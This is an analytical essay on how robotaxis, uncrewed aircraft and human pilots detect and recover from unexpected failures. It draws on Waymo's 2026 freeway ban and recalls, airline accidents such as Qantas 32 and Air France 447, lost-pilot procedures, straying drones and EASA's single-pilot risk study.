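On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways. It called them "an imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo suspended its freeway rides in every other market the same day. It said that the recent construction-zone entries had caused no collisions or injuries, and that it would continue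 freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel.

The DMV stressed that the November incidents happened after Waymo's corrective actions, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*. Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other road situations. Detection and response matter equally, since the June filing had named failures of both.

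Waymo filed two more recalls on 19 November, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where a person directs traffic. Each covers all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). The company had finished the update for directed traffic on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. AutoSpies reports that the closed-lane filing lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November.

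That makes 11 incidents in about six weeks, compared with the 13 construction-zone entries that the June filing lists for April and May. The June software left a serious problem unsolved, but these figures don't establish that it achieved nothing, because the new recall covers closed lanes of every kind, the fleet had grown by about 16%, and neither filing gives the number of freeway miles.

Most of these entries came in groups, with five on one day in Phoenix, seven on one day in the Bay Area and three near Burlingame. When a human driver misreads a row of cones, the next driver will probably read it correctly, but cars running the same software are likely to repeat the mistake until somebody intervenes. A fleet could prevent these repeats by alerting the other cars within minutes of the first error, but the first car or a person would have to detect that error.

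### What remote assistance can do

Waymo calls its remote advisers "fleet response" agents, and some of them work from the Philippines. They respond to requests from the car, which can reject their advice. This gives some protection against bad advice but could also leave a car stuck. Smith raises the possibility that the cars rejected all the available suggestions during the blackout.

Remote assistance suits a car stopped at a dark traffic signal much better than one speeding through a construction zone. At 65 mph, a car would travel nearly 300 metres in the 10 seconds an adviser might take to understand the scene and reply. The greater problem is that a car that has failed to recognise the zone has nothing to trigger a request for help. Waymo's June remedy included more remote assistance for cars that enter a freeway construction zone, but this works only if the car or someone at the company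 detects that it has entered one.

Sometimes a person on the street notices a problem before the car does. Austin police officers have learned to knock on the window of an empty Waymo to make it call for support, according to GSMinfo. This works when the car is stationary and an officer is beside it.

Human advisers can also be wrong, for some of the same reasons as the car. They see the road largely through the car's cameras, so whatever blocks a camera also blocks their view. In the crash of 8 May, an adviser who joined after the officer had disappeared from view might also have seen a clear junction and told the car to go. To avoid that mistake, the adviser would have needed to know what had happened a few seconds earlier.

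### How the crash record compares with human drivers

According to BGR, Waymo claimed around December 2025 that its cars had 80% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers, and 91% fewer that cause serious injuries. It also claimed a 92% reduction in accidents involving pedestrians. If these figures are even roughly right, the cars have spared many people from injury, and any fair judgement of the failures above has to take that into account.

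Waymo's comparisons of its robotaxis with human drivers are still the company's own claims, and the results depend on the method. The national average for human drivers includes trips on rural roads, in snow and while drunk, so using it would make a robotaxi that works mainly in sunny cities look safer by comparison. Waymo says it uses statistically comparable human benchmarks. People also often settle minor bumps without reporting them, whereas a robotaxi records everything. This would make the robotaxi look worse in counts of small crashes, but it matters less for serious ones.

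In *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways*, the Los Angeles Times analysed federal data and found that Waymo's crash rate per million miles is falling, even though the number of accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the company put more cars on the road. This supports the claim that the cars are improving, but it doesn't show how they compare with human drivers.

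The record is too short to prove much about deaths. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven, and Waymo reported in December 2025 that it had driven just over 100 million driverless miles. A fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have more than a one-in-four chance of covering that distance without a death. Texas Public Radio reports Tesla's claim that its robotaxis have caused no injuries since mid-2025, but this is also hard to interpret without knowing how far they have driven.

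Robotaxis can also have a low average crash rate and still perform poorly in unusual situations. Suppose that 0.1% of miles are unusual, and that human drivers crash 4 times per million ordinary miles and 40 times per million unusual ones. Suppose also that robotaxis crash 80% less often than people on ordinary miles but ten times as often on unusual ones. The table shows the number of crashes in 100 million miles, rounded to whole numbers.

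| | Ordinary miles | Unusual miles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human drivers | 400 | 4 | 404 |
| Robotaxis | 80 | 40 | 120 |

The overall crash rate cannot show how well robotaxis handle unusual situations. In a hypothetical example, they could have 70% fewer crashes than human drivers overall but do ten times worse than them whenever something unusual happens. Waymo's cars may be no worse than people in such situations. To find out, researchers would need separate crash rates for events such as roadworks and power cuts, for both human drivers and robotaxis.

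Crash rates also leave out harm that involves no collision, such as the ambulance delayed for 40 minutes and the cars that entered construction zones. According to Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*, a CNN investigation found that the cars may reduce many of the risks that come with human drivers while disrupting emergency services and having close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. San Francisco's bus drivers have recorded more than 100 problems with Waymo's cars, GSMinfo reports, and Cummings estimates that each such delay takes about 20 minutes to resolve.

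## How well do human operators cope with the unexpected?

Most road crashes leave little record of what the driver noticed, so it is hard to measure how well people drive in unusual situations. Airline flights are much better documented. Recorders store the instrument readings and the crew's conversation, trained observers ride along on some ordinary flights, and investigators can spend years on one accident. Airline pilots also train for emergencies more than most operators do, so their performance is probably close to the best that people can manage.

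### What accident records leave out

Analyses implicate human error in up to 80% of accidents, which some companies take as a reason to remove pilots. Uber, for example, once planned air taxis for cities and wanted to make them fully autonomous as quickly as possible. In the NASA report *Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation*, Holbrook, Stewart and colleagues (2019) argue that such plans ignore what pilots do right. Investigators record the errors that lead to accidents, but they usually have nothing to investigate when a pilot prevents one.

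They compare this with a problem from the Second World War, when Allied engineers mapped the bullet holes in returning aircraft to decide where to add armour. The statistician Abraham Wald realised that the armour belonged where there were no holes, because aircraft hit in those places had not come back. Aviation now has the opposite gap, with detailed records of flights that crashed but very little on flights that a pilot saved.

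A working group on flight-deck automation found that crews deal with aircraft malfunctions on 20% of flights, based on safety audits in which observers watch crews on normal flights. In most cases the crew recovers without disruption. Holbrook and colleagues call these recoveries evidence of graceful degradation, in which the crew makes up for whatever the machine has lost.

Pilots rarely report such recoveries because they see them as part of the job. Flight data can reveal some of them, but not why the pilots acted as they did. For example, an analysis of more than 10 million flights into 32 American airports found that only 12.4% kept fully to the published heights and routes for their arrival. Some of the pilots who deviated may have been avoiding storms, while others may have been imprecise.

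### The figure of 157,000 interventions

A more striking number appears in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024), an article that a NASA team wrote for the magazine of the Air Line Pilots Association, a pilots' union. It claims that pilots intervene to keep flights safe more than 157,000 times for every accident to which human error contributes. Its inputs are the 20% figure and worldwide data on jets from 2007 to 2016, when there were about 629,000 successful flights for each accident. The article does not print the last step of the calculation, but NASA's 80% share for human error reproduces the result:

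$$629{,}000 \times 0.20 = 125{,}800, \qquad \frac{125{,}800}{0.80} = 157{,}250$$

The arithmetic is correct, but most of these interventions did not avert a crash. If they had, one flight in five would crash without a pilot's intervention. If a share $s$ of the interventions prevented an accident, pilots prevented $157{,}250 \times s$ accidents for each one involving human error.

| Share of interventions that prevented an accident | Accidents prevented per accident involving human error |
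|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 157 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 16 |
| 1 in 157,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.16 |

Pilots look indispensable in the first row and harmful in the last, and the article gives no estimate of $s$. Etherington, Kramer and colleagues remark in *Information Management to Mitigate Loss of Control Airline Accidents* that many pilots can go a whole career without experiencing a failure. Yet at the 20% rate, a pilot who makes 400 flights a year would encounter 80 malfunctions in that time. Both can be true only if most of those malfunctions are minor, which suggests that $s$ is small.

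The comparison is also lopsided, because it counts every malfunction that a crew handled but only those errors that ended in an accident. It leaves out the many errors that pilots or their colleagues catch in time. To decide whether a machine should replace pilots, we would also need to know how many of the accidents that crews prevented would have happened with the machine in control.

The US government's Volpe Center review *Flightcrew Response to Aircraft System Failures* (Chandra, Sparko and Kendra, 2023) describes the 20% figure more cautiously, as flights on which malfunctions were "identified as a threat". That doesn't mean each one required a rescue. The review also reports that malfunctions were a factor in 15% of the accidents the working group studied.

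If crews often failed to cope with malfunctions, we would expect malfunctions to be more common in accidents than on ordinary flights. They were not, which suggests that crews handle them well, that most are harmless, or both. However, the group studied only 26 accidents, so 15% is about four, and the criteria for "a factor" in an accident may be stricter than those for "a threat" on a normal flight.

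### Taking one pilot away

NASA and the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), tried to measure what pilots contribute by changing the size of the crew. In the experiment, described by Kramer, Etherington and colleagues in *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety during Hydraulic Systems Failure*, 36 pilots from five airlines formed 18 crews and flew a Boeing 737-800 simulator from Denver to Albuquerque, around storms and with a live air traffic controller. On some flights, both pilots worked together. On others, one flew while the other rested, unable to see or hear the cockpit until called back, and on the rest, one pilot flew alone.

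One of the six kinds of failure the researchers introduced was unreliable airspeed. An aircraft measures its airspeed with pitot tubes, small forward-facing tubes that sense the pressure of the oncoming air. If ice or an insect nest blocks a tube, the display may show a believable but wrong speed. The crew has to notice the problem, work out which reading to trust and keep the aircraft flying safely in the meantime. *Quantifying Pilot Contribution to Flight Safety During an In-Flight Airspeed Failure* (Etherington, Collins and colleagues, 2017) examines how the crews responded.

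Werfelman (2018) reports in *Cutting Back?*, a summary of the overall results, that every crew landed safely, whatever the failure and whether one or two pilots were flying. Pilots made errors in all three set-ups. Two-pilot crews used checklists more consistently and accurately and stayed closer to the intended flight path. Lone pilots had a significantly higher workload, dropped some tasks and skipped steps. Most pilots rated flying alone with a failure as completely unacceptable.

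Kramer and colleagues give exact figures for another failure, a large hydraulic leak, which six crews faced in each set-up. Two-pilot crews took 0.9 minutes on average to start the correct checklist, compared with about 3 minutes in each of the other set-ups. Where one pilot had been resting, the study's design explains most of the delay, because the researchers made the flying pilot wait two minutes for help, and only one of the six started the checklist alone. The lone pilots were not waiting for help, but they had to fly by hand at first because the failure had disconnected the autopilot.

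Two of the six lone pilots also lost track of what the aircraft was doing. One, a captain, asked to circle while he worked on the fault. He meant to hold his altitude but selected the wrong mode. The aircraft descended almost 2,000 feet in 20 seconds before he noticed, and during the flight he blamed the wrong setting.

The other, a first officer, was busy with checklists when the aircraft began a descent that he had not actively started. It lost 12,000 feet in almost ten minutes before he switched on the remaining autopilot. The controller had already cleared him to descend, so he broke no rule. None of the 12 crews with a second pilot had a similar lapse. If two lapses fell at random among the 18 runs, both would involve lone pilots about 10% of the time, so chance could explain the difference.

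The experiment measured the benefit of adding a second pilot but couldn't measure the benefit of having a pilot at all, because every flight had at least one. Boeing had also anticipated the hydraulic leak, which had its own page in the crew's handbook. The leak therefore tested how well people carry out a prepared response, which they mostly did well, and not the separate skill of inventing one.

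### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, a Qantas Airbus A380 left Singapore for Sydney with 469 people on board. About four minutes later, a turbine disc burst in one of its four engines. Fragments tore through the left wing, cutting wiring and puncturing fuel tanks.

The aircraft's display listed each fault with the steps to take, and the crew received more than 50 messages. They spent about 50 minutes working through them while the aircraft circled near Singapore. Engineers had designed the procedures mainly for single faults or small groups of related ones, and no checklist covered this combination.

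The crew had more help than usual. Five pilots were in the cockpit instead of the normal three, because one captain was assessing the flight's commander and another was supervising the assessment. The second officer went into the cabin to look for damage. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed to his entertainment screen, where the view from a tail camera showed fluid trailing from the left wing. The second officer then looked at the wing and saw it was leaking fuel.

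This changed how the crew treated some of the instructions on the display. One instruction was to transfer fuel between tanks to correct an imbalance. They decided not to, because they couldn't be sure the fuel system was intact, and fuel pumped into a leaking tank might have been lost.

The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later said that he stopped trying to follow everything that had failed and asked what still worked. The crew then only had to show that the remaining systems were enough to land, which was a much smaller problem than understanding every fault.

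They checked this in two ways. For the landing distance, they entered the aircraft's condition into a laptop program, which at first produced no answer. The crew rechecked their inputs and removed the ones for a wet runway, because the runway was dry. The program then calculated that the aircraft could stop on the 4,000-metre runway with a little over 100 metres to spare.

That margin left almost no room for excess speed. Stopping distance grows roughly with the square of the speed, so the aircraft could exceed its planned speed by a factor of only

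$$\sqrt{\frac{4{,}000}{3{,}900}} \approx 1.013$$

or about 2 knots at an approach speed of around 165. The estimate is rough, since it treats the whole distance as braking.

The crew also tested whether they could control the aircraft, first with gentle manoeuvres while circling, then at a lower speed as they extended the flaps, and again after lowering the wheels with the emergency system. They ran each test high enough to recover if the aircraft responded badly.

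The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. Fuel was leaking near very hot brakes, and the crew could not shut down one engine. Because an evacuation by slide could have put people close to the fuel and the running engine, the crew kept the passengers on board while firefighters sprayed foam, and nobody was hurt.

The crew's success was partly due to the aircraft. The A380 remained controllable despite the damage, and its automation could still do part of the flying, which gave the crew time to think. A crew of two with a burning wing would have had neither that time nor an extra person to help monitor the situation.

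### When the instruments mislead the crew

Chandra and colleagues examined Qantas 32 and four other accidents the FAA had selected. In three of the five, the aircraft's computers acted on false data about the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. On Qantas 72 in 2008, an Airbus A330 twice pitched down without warning, injuring many people on board, but the crew regained control and landed. On Lion Air 610 in 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines 302 in 2019, software on the Boeing 737 MAX repeatedly pushed the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Both crews lost control, and 346 people died.

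The same fault had occurred on the Lion Air aircraft the evening before, with different pilots. That captain compared the displays on both sides of the cockpit with the standby instruments and concluded that his own were wrong. When the nose kept moving down, the crew cut the power to the motor responsible and flew on to Jakarta. They had a third pilot with them. Neither crew had been told that the software existed. The first crew left the step that had saved them, cutting the power, out of their maintenance log entry, so the next crew did not benefit from it.

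In the Volpe review, Chandra and colleagues find that experience matters, that experienced crews' decisions were "well reasoned, well timed, and effective", and that time pressure and workload affect how crews respond. These conclusions are plausible, but knowing that a crew survived makes it easy to see its reasoning as good, and the researchers call their observations somewhat speculative. They also read 20 reports that aviation staff had filed about less serious malfunctions, and found that pilots had difficulty deciding when to stop troubleshooting and start planning to land elsewhere.

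False airspeed is especially confusing because it can set off overspeed and stall warnings at the same time. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. A pilot who believes the overspeed warning will slow down, which makes a stall more likely. Etherington and colleagues, in their paper on information management, describe how skilled pilots resolve the conflict by comparing each reading with the aircraft's attitude (how far the nose points up or down) and engine power. A given combination of the two produces a roughly predictable speed. Schiaparelli's software made the same kind of check between its radar and its inertial unit, but a pilot can also reconsider which instrument to distrust.

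Pilots can reconsider and still choose wrongly. In April 1991, the captain's airspeed display on a large corporate jet gave odd readings. On the next flight, the first officer's display showed the speed rising, and an overspeed warning sounded. The crew reduced power, and the captain's display showed the speed falling. Because of the previous flight, they assumed that the captain's display was faulty again. It was correct, and the aircraft stalled, although the crew recovered and landed safely. People can draw on background knowledge that simple monitors lack, such as the memory of an earlier fault, but here it misled the crew.

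Silva and Nicholson (2012), in *Categorization of Unreliable Airspeed Events Using Rasmussen’s Human Performance Model*, sorted events by whether the crew failed to detect the problem, understand it, choose an action or carry it out. The largest breakdown was in understanding, and for pilots, as for landers, noticing a disagreement is easier than working out what it means.

### Air France 447

Air France 447 was an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board. In the early hours of 1 June 2009, at 35,000 feet over the Atlantic, ice crystals blocked the pitot tubes it used to measure airspeed. The aircraft had three independent airspeed measurements, but all were vulnerable to the same ice. The computers detected that the readings disagreed. The autopilot disconnected, and the flight-control software dropped the protection that normally prevents pilots from stalling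 the aircraft.

According to the French investigators, the false readings lasted about a minute at most. The crew could have waited them out by keeping the aircraft's attitude and power steady. But the captain was on a rest break, and the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed to almost 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled.

A stall warning then sounded continuously for 54 seconds, but neither co-pilot mentioned it. The remedy for a stall is to lower the nose, but the co-pilot flying the plane kept pulling back on the controls for most of the descent. At one point he said they seemed to be going very fast, which suggests he feared they were overspeeding rather than stalling.

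The captain came back about a minute and a half after the autopilot had disconnected. At almost the same moment the stall warning stopped, although the stall was getting worse. The measured speed had dropped so low that the software treated the angle-of-attack data as invalid and switched the warning off. When the co-pilot briefly lowered the nose, which was the right action, the readings became valid and the warning came back.

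The captain had missed the climb and had to work out the situation from instrument readings that nobody could explain to him. With less than a minute left, the co-pilot said that he had been pulling the nose up for some time, and the captain told him not to climb. By then they were too low to recover. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, and everyone on board died.

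The investigators pointed to training and the cockpit display as well as the crew's actions. Neither co-pilot had trained to fly by hand or handle false airspeed readings at high altitude. The display that guides a pilot's steering disappeared and reappeared, and at times it showed a nose-up command. *Unreliable Airspeed* (Fucke, Nicholson and Mumaw, 2012) describes a large industry analysis, carried out after the accident, of how crews perform in such situations.

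One crew's failure is also weak evidence about crews in general. The investigators reviewed more than a dozen earlier cases in which similar aircraft had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude, and those crews had kept control. Even so, the missed stall is hard to dismiss as bad luck, because the warning was loud, correct and specific, and this crew either did not believe it or did not take it in.

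### Varig 254

The crew of Varig 254 had hours to correct their mistake, compared with minutes for the Air France crew. On 3 September 1989, their Boeing 737 was due to fly about 450 kilometres from Marabá to Belém, in northern Brazil. The flight plan gave the heading as "0270". Varig had recently added a fourth digit for tenths of a degree, so this meant 27.0 degrees, roughly north-north-east. The captain read it as 270 degrees, due west by the compass, and the first officer copied his setting instead of checking the plan.

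The two headings differ by 117 degrees. After flying the planned distance, the aircraft's distance from Belém was therefore about

$$2 \times 450 \times \sin\!\left(\frac{117^\circ}{2}\right) \approx 770 \text{ km}$$

By the time the crew expected to be landing, they were much further from Belém than when they had taken off.

The pilots had plenty of clues that they were off course. The setting sun was in front of the aircraft when it should have been on the left. They could not see the city or pick up its navigation beacon. They tuned in to other radio stations but misidentified them, so the signals seemed to confirm a position that was hundreds of kilometres wrong.

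For much of the flight, the captain did not tell air traffic control that he was lost. If he had said so early on, someone on the ground might have read back the flight plan or asked where the sun was. The aircraft ran out of fuel after more than three hours, and the crew had to land on the rainforest in the dark. More than 40 of the 54 people on board survived, which is a credit to the captain's flying. Rescuers took about two days to reach them because nobody knew where the aircraft had come down.

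The original mistake was easy to make. In a widely repeated account, somebody later gave the same flight plan to 21 airline pilots, and 15 of them misread the heading in the same way. Human pilots can therefore share a weakness, much like robotaxis running the same software. A second pilot is a poor safeguard against such a mistake if he copies the first pilot's answer, or even if he reads the same ambiguous page himself.

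### Why people miss their own errors

Psychologists distinguish slips, in which someone intends the right action but does something else, from mistakes, in which the intention is wrong. Slips are easier to notice because the result doesn't match the intention. The lone captain in NASA's simulator wanted to stay at one altitude, so he noticed when the altimeter showed a descent. The Varig captain intended to fly at 270 degrees and his compass showed 270, so comparing the two didn't reveal his mistake.

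David Woods found this pattern in 1984, when he studied crews in simulated emergencies at nuclear power stations. The crews noticed about half of their errors in carrying out a plan but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were discovered only by people who came in from outside. An outsider has not built up the chain of explanations that makes the wrong diagnosis seem reasonable.

This helps to explain fixation, in which people hold on to a diagnosis and explain away the evidence against it. Explaining away one piece of evidence can be sensible. For example, a pilot who can't receive a beacon may be right to suspect the beacon. But it is a mistake to keep doing so when several clues point the same way. If a crew were right about its position, and each of four independent anomalies had a one-in-ten chance of occurring anyway, all four would occur together only one time in 10,000. A crew that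 considers each anomaly separately misses this, because each one seems ordinary by itself.

Startle causes problems much faster. FlightGlobal reports that in October 2013 a United Airlines Boeing 757 was descending towards Dublin when the first officer saw a false low-airspeed reading. Believing that the aircraft was about to stall, he pushed the nose down sharply, which would have been a good response to a real stall. Irish investigators noted that a startled person may focus on whatever caused the surprise and miss other warnings. The Air France crew made the opposite error when they did not respond to a real alarm, so training pilots either to react faster or to distrust their instruments more would help with only one of the two errors.

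Practice seems to help with both speed and diagnosis, although the evidence is thin. In a study with 16 pilots in an Airbus A320 simulator, airline pilots took nearly twice as long as test pilots to react to unreliable airspeed, according to AeroSafety World's *Managing the Unexpected*. Test pilots deal with odd behaviour as part of their job, but airlines and manufacturers also select them for their ability to handle it, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

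Surprise is only part of the problem. Chandra and colleagues describe a study in which 16 Boeing 737 pilots recalled emergency steps while sitting in front of a poster of a cockpit. Even in this calm setting, pilots who had not expected the test had trouble identifying the failure and choosing the right procedure. In another study, crews with a short printed checklist took longer but made fewer errors than crews who relied on memory. People, like machines, often do better with a fallback prepared in advance.

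Reluctance to confess is different because the person may already know that something is wrong. A captain who admits to being lost risks embarrassment and perhaps his job, while staying silent has no consequences for him if he finds the airport in the next few minutes. The longer he waits, the worse the admission looks, so he is more tempted to keep waiting. The lone captain in the simulator had much less to lose and readily told the researchers that he was upset with himself about the descent. Confidential incident reporting is meant to make it similarly safe for pilots to admit mistakes in real flying.

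A second person can counter all of these problems, but only if they have independent information and are willing to speak. The Qantas passenger who saw the fuel leak could see something the pilots could not. The Air France captain had a fresh mind but knew too little about what had just happened, and the Varig first officer had only the captain's number to go on. Changing the goal can also help when a crew cannot work out what has gone wrong. If the Varig crew had stopped trying to find Belém and looked for any runway while they still had fuel, they would not have needed to know how they had got lost.

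### Whose successes people remember

The best-known examples of human improvisation come from crews who survived to describe it. De Crespigny wrote a bestselling book about Qantas 32, and a film was made about US Airways 1549, which landed on the Hudson River in 2009 after birds disabled both engines. Crews who improvised just as cleverly and died could not explain what they were trying to do, so improvisation seems more reliable than it is. Records of routine saves are also missing, which makes pilots seem less useful than they are. Without counts of failed improvisations and routine saves, we can't tell which bias is larger.

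People also judge the same decision differently depending on its outcome. Holbrook and colleagues criticise existing classifications for confusing good behaviour with good results. The Qantas crew spent 50 minutes working through fault messages while fuel leaked from a wing. Because everyone survived, this now looks like patience. If the wing had caught fire during that time, instructors might be using the flight to teach crews to land sooner.

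## What is lost when no operator is there to report being lost?

The captain of Varig 254 flew the wrong way for much of an evening without telling air traffic control that he was lost. Flying instructors try to prevent this with a mnemonic, the five Cs: climb, communicate, confess, comply and conserve. CFI Notebook's *Lost Aircraft Procedures* tells pilots to apply them in whatever order suits the circumstances. The U.S. Navy's *T-45C TS, ADV, & IUT NFamFP-02* (1999), a training text for jet pilots, puts "confess" first and tells the pilot to admit the problem both to himself and to the controller.

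A pilot who admits to himself that he is lost has detected the failure. Admitting it to others brings in people who have information he lacks, and an aircraft with nobody on board needs some other way to bring them in.

### What a lost pilot's call supplies

According to the FAA's manual for pilots, reprinted in Angle of Attack's *AIM Decoded*, a pilot who merely becomes doubtful about position, fuel or weather already has an urgent problem. The manual warns that people have died because pilots delayed calling for help. Such a low threshold for calling must produce some false alarms. The U.S. Navy's *Operational Navigation Flight Training Instruction* describes how an anxious pilot who is exactly on course can miss an expected landmark and take this as proof of being lost.

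A needless call does little harm, though. Britain's Distress and Diversion cell, a Royal Air Force unit, can fix the position of an aircraft in an emergency, according to the UK CAA's *CAP 493 Supplementary Instruction*. Pilots may also call it to practise. In a sample exchange in FLYER's *D&D control room*, the pilot learns that the aircraft is 1.5 nautical miles south of Grantham and gets a heading and distance to Fenland.

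The FAA lists what an emergency call should contain, including the nature of the problem, the pilot's intentions and request, the altitude, the fuel left in minutes and the number of people on board. A lost pilot gives the last known position, the time and the heading flown since. Suppose a light aircraft flies at 120 knots and its pilot recognised a landmark 20 minutes ago. It should now be about 40 nautical miles further along its heading. If an unknown wind of up to $w$ knots has been pushing it for $t$ hours, it lies somewhere in a circle with an area of

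$$A = \pi (w t)^2$$

The search area grows with the square of the delay. In a wind of up to 20 knots, it is about 140 square nautical miles after 20 minutes and about 5,000 after two hours.

The call also prompts staff to ask for details the pilot forgot to mention. FAA's *Chapter 3. Emergency Services* tells staff helping a disoriented pilot to establish the weather conditions, remaining fuel, altitude and heading.

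A lost pilot who calls for help also gives other people a description they can act on. The pilot has judged that the flight no longer makes sense as planned, and the call leaves a record that other crews can learn from.

A machine can usually describe its situation better than a frightened pilot can, sending its position, fuel and altitude every second. But it can use only the categories its designers gave it. Cruise's driverless car recorded its collision with a woman in front of it as a side impact, which would have misled anyone relying on that entry about what had happened.

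A machine can also request help easily, and remote assistance for robotaxis depends on such requests, but deciding when to ask is difficult. Researchers in Umeå University's project plan to study this in navigation, planning and homes equipped for elderly care.

The judgement is the hardest part to automate. Software can check whether its goal is still within reach, for example by comparing the remaining fuel with the remaining distance. Checking whether the goal is still worth reaching would require some representation of the task's purpose. Suppose the delivery robot is taking groceries to a street that firefighters have just evacuated because of a gas leak. The data from its wheels, camera and map are all consistent, so a monitor that compares them has nothing to flag. A human courier would see residents hurrying away and turn round. A vision-language model might well reach the same conclusion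 from a photograph, but only if somebody had programmed the robot to ask it.

### Aircraft with nobody on board

Operators of large uncrewed aircraft prepare carefully for losing the radio link through which they control the aircraft. If no commands arrive for a set time, the aircraft transmits a special transponder code, 7400 in the United States, to alert controllers to the lost link, and follows a plan that its operator prepared before the flight. Typically, it flies to a point where the link may return, circles there for a set time, and then lands or ditches at a chosen place. Many small consumer drones simply fly back to where they took off.

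This works well because controllers who know the plan can keep other traffic out of the way. The aircraft reports its own failure through the code, but the code covers only the lost link. An aircraft that has lost its link can normally still determine its position correctly, and the procedure depends on that.

The procedure can also fail to run. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an uncrewed helicopter, lost its link over Maryland, and a software fault kept it from returning as programmed. It flew about 23 miles and entered the restricted airspace around Washington before its operators regained control through another ground station.

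The Tu-141 that crashed in Zagreb, Croatia, on 10 March 2022 is a closer parallel to a lost crew. It was a Soviet-designed reconnaissance drone, a jet of about six tonnes that flies a route programmed before launch and normally lands by parachute. This one came from Ukraine, which Russia had invaded two weeks earlier. It flew over a corner of Romania for about three minutes, Hungary for about 40 minutes and Croatia for several minutes. At about 11 p.m. it crashed near a student residence, damaging parked cars but hurting nobody. Russia and Ukraine both denied that the drone was theirs, and why it left its route remains unclear.

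A crew in that position would have seen the lights of one peaceful town after another and had a radio. NATO said its radars had tracked the drone, but nobody watching the radar could find out what it was meant to do, whether it was armed or how much fuel it had left. A pilot could have told them all of this in a few seconds.

A time limit would at least have shortened the flight, because a clock keeps working when navigation fails. But the drone would then have come down wherever it was, which in central Europe could easily have been another town.

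Electronic warfare has since sent other drones off course. Jamming drowns out the signals from navigation satellites, so the receiver cannot compute a position and the loss is easy to detect. Spoofing replaces those signals with false ones, so the receiver computes a plausible but wrong position. A spoofed aircraft can therefore follow its return procedure correctly and still arrive in the wrong country.

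In August 2025, a drone came down in southern Estonia. Estonian officials said it was probably Ukrainian, that its target had been in Russia, and that Russian interference had pushed it off course. The following month, about 20 drones crossed into Poland in one night. Belarus said jamming had made drones lose their way, while the Polish government called the incursion deliberate. A pilot who strays across a border can say he is lost and answer questions about it, although he may lie. Wreckage gives investigators much less evidence of whether someone sent a drone across the border deliberately or it strayed.

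### Flying with one pilot

Aircraft manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during the cruise on long routes while the other sleeps outside the cockpit. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a study of whether this could be as safe as having two pilots at the controls. Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, concluded that equal safety "can currently not be demonstrated".

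The researchers went through the crew's tasks and possible emergencies one at a time, from a routine radio call to a hijacking, and considered what would change if only one pilot was at the controls. They used published research, interviews with the industry, a large survey of pilots and two simulator experiments. For the experiments, they assumed the resting pilot would be away for 150 minutes.

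One major hazard was that the lone pilot might fall ill or asleep without anybody noticing. In an older study that simulated subtle incapacitation in one pilot, the other took between 30 seconds and 4 minutes to detect it, with an average of 90 seconds. Rutten and colleagues found no single instrument that could detect every form of incapacitation. Eye trackers may struggle with sunglasses and changing light. Software that looks for illogical inputs is of little use during cruise, when a healthy pilot may touch nothing for a long time. Cabin crew could check on the pilot every 15 minutes, but even if they always recognised the illness, they would discover it 7.5 minutes after it began on average, assuming it began at a random moment. That is five times the average in the study, and cargo flights often have no cabin crew.

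Sudden medical incapacitation is rare. *Report on Pilot Incapacitation Management* (Rutten, Roelen and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of up to 0.45 cases per million flight hours. Milder trouble seems far more common. Pilots in the project's survey reported noticing subtle incapacitation in a colleague about twice per 1,000 flight hours, which is more than 4,000 times as often. The comparison is loose because the survey didn't define the term and many answers probably refer to tiredness. But tiredness is itself a concern for a pilot flying alone. In one of the simulator experiments, 80% of the crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots believed they had briefly fallen asleep.

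The sleeping pilot is a slow fallback. People can be groggy for up to 35 minutes after waking, and they judge their own grogginess poorly. Under the trial procedure, woken pilots were supposed to wait before taking part in decisions, but most participants had difficulty sticking to this. If the cabin loses pressure at 35,000 feet, a person has 15 to 30 seconds of useful consciousness. In that time, the sleeping pilot would have to wake up, understand what was happening and put on an oxygen mask.

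A lone pilot also has nobody to check their decisions. During a simulated medical emergency in the cabin, one pilot made an error in choosing a diversion airport, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned. Rutten and colleagues consider failures that trigger no warning, such as GPS spoofing, the hardest to detect. Detecting one depends on the pilot's training, experience and alertness, and a long solo cruise reduces alertness. In the medical emergency experiment, pilots who expected trouble and called their colleague early had a lower workload than those who waited, which also supported the advice to lost pilots.

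The study considered many remedies. Crews could brief each other at every handover and prepare diversion plans before take-off. Controllers could send text messages that a returning pilot can read. The aircraft could automatically avoid collisions and descend after a loss of cabin pressure. These measures suit tasks that designers can predict, but the study found no technical or procedural substitute for the general habit of one pilot checking another.

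The researchers reached their conclusion partly because they could not judge how well the systems being developed would work, as manufacturers had not provided details. Crews dealt with an engine fire equally well whether or not they had just cut short a solo period, although the resting pilot was already awake and in the cockpit when the fire began. The study therefore doesn't show that flying with one pilot in the cruise must be less safe.

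EASA now wants manufacturers to develop the new cockpit technology and prove its benefit on flights that still have two pilots. Starting there is sensible because a monitor that misses a sick pilot does little harm while a second pilot is in the cockpit. The agency is also preparing for operations with fewer people. Its latest concept paper on artificial intelligence, from June 2026, covers uses in which the human is remote or "not present during the operation", according to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*.

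### The power to break a rule

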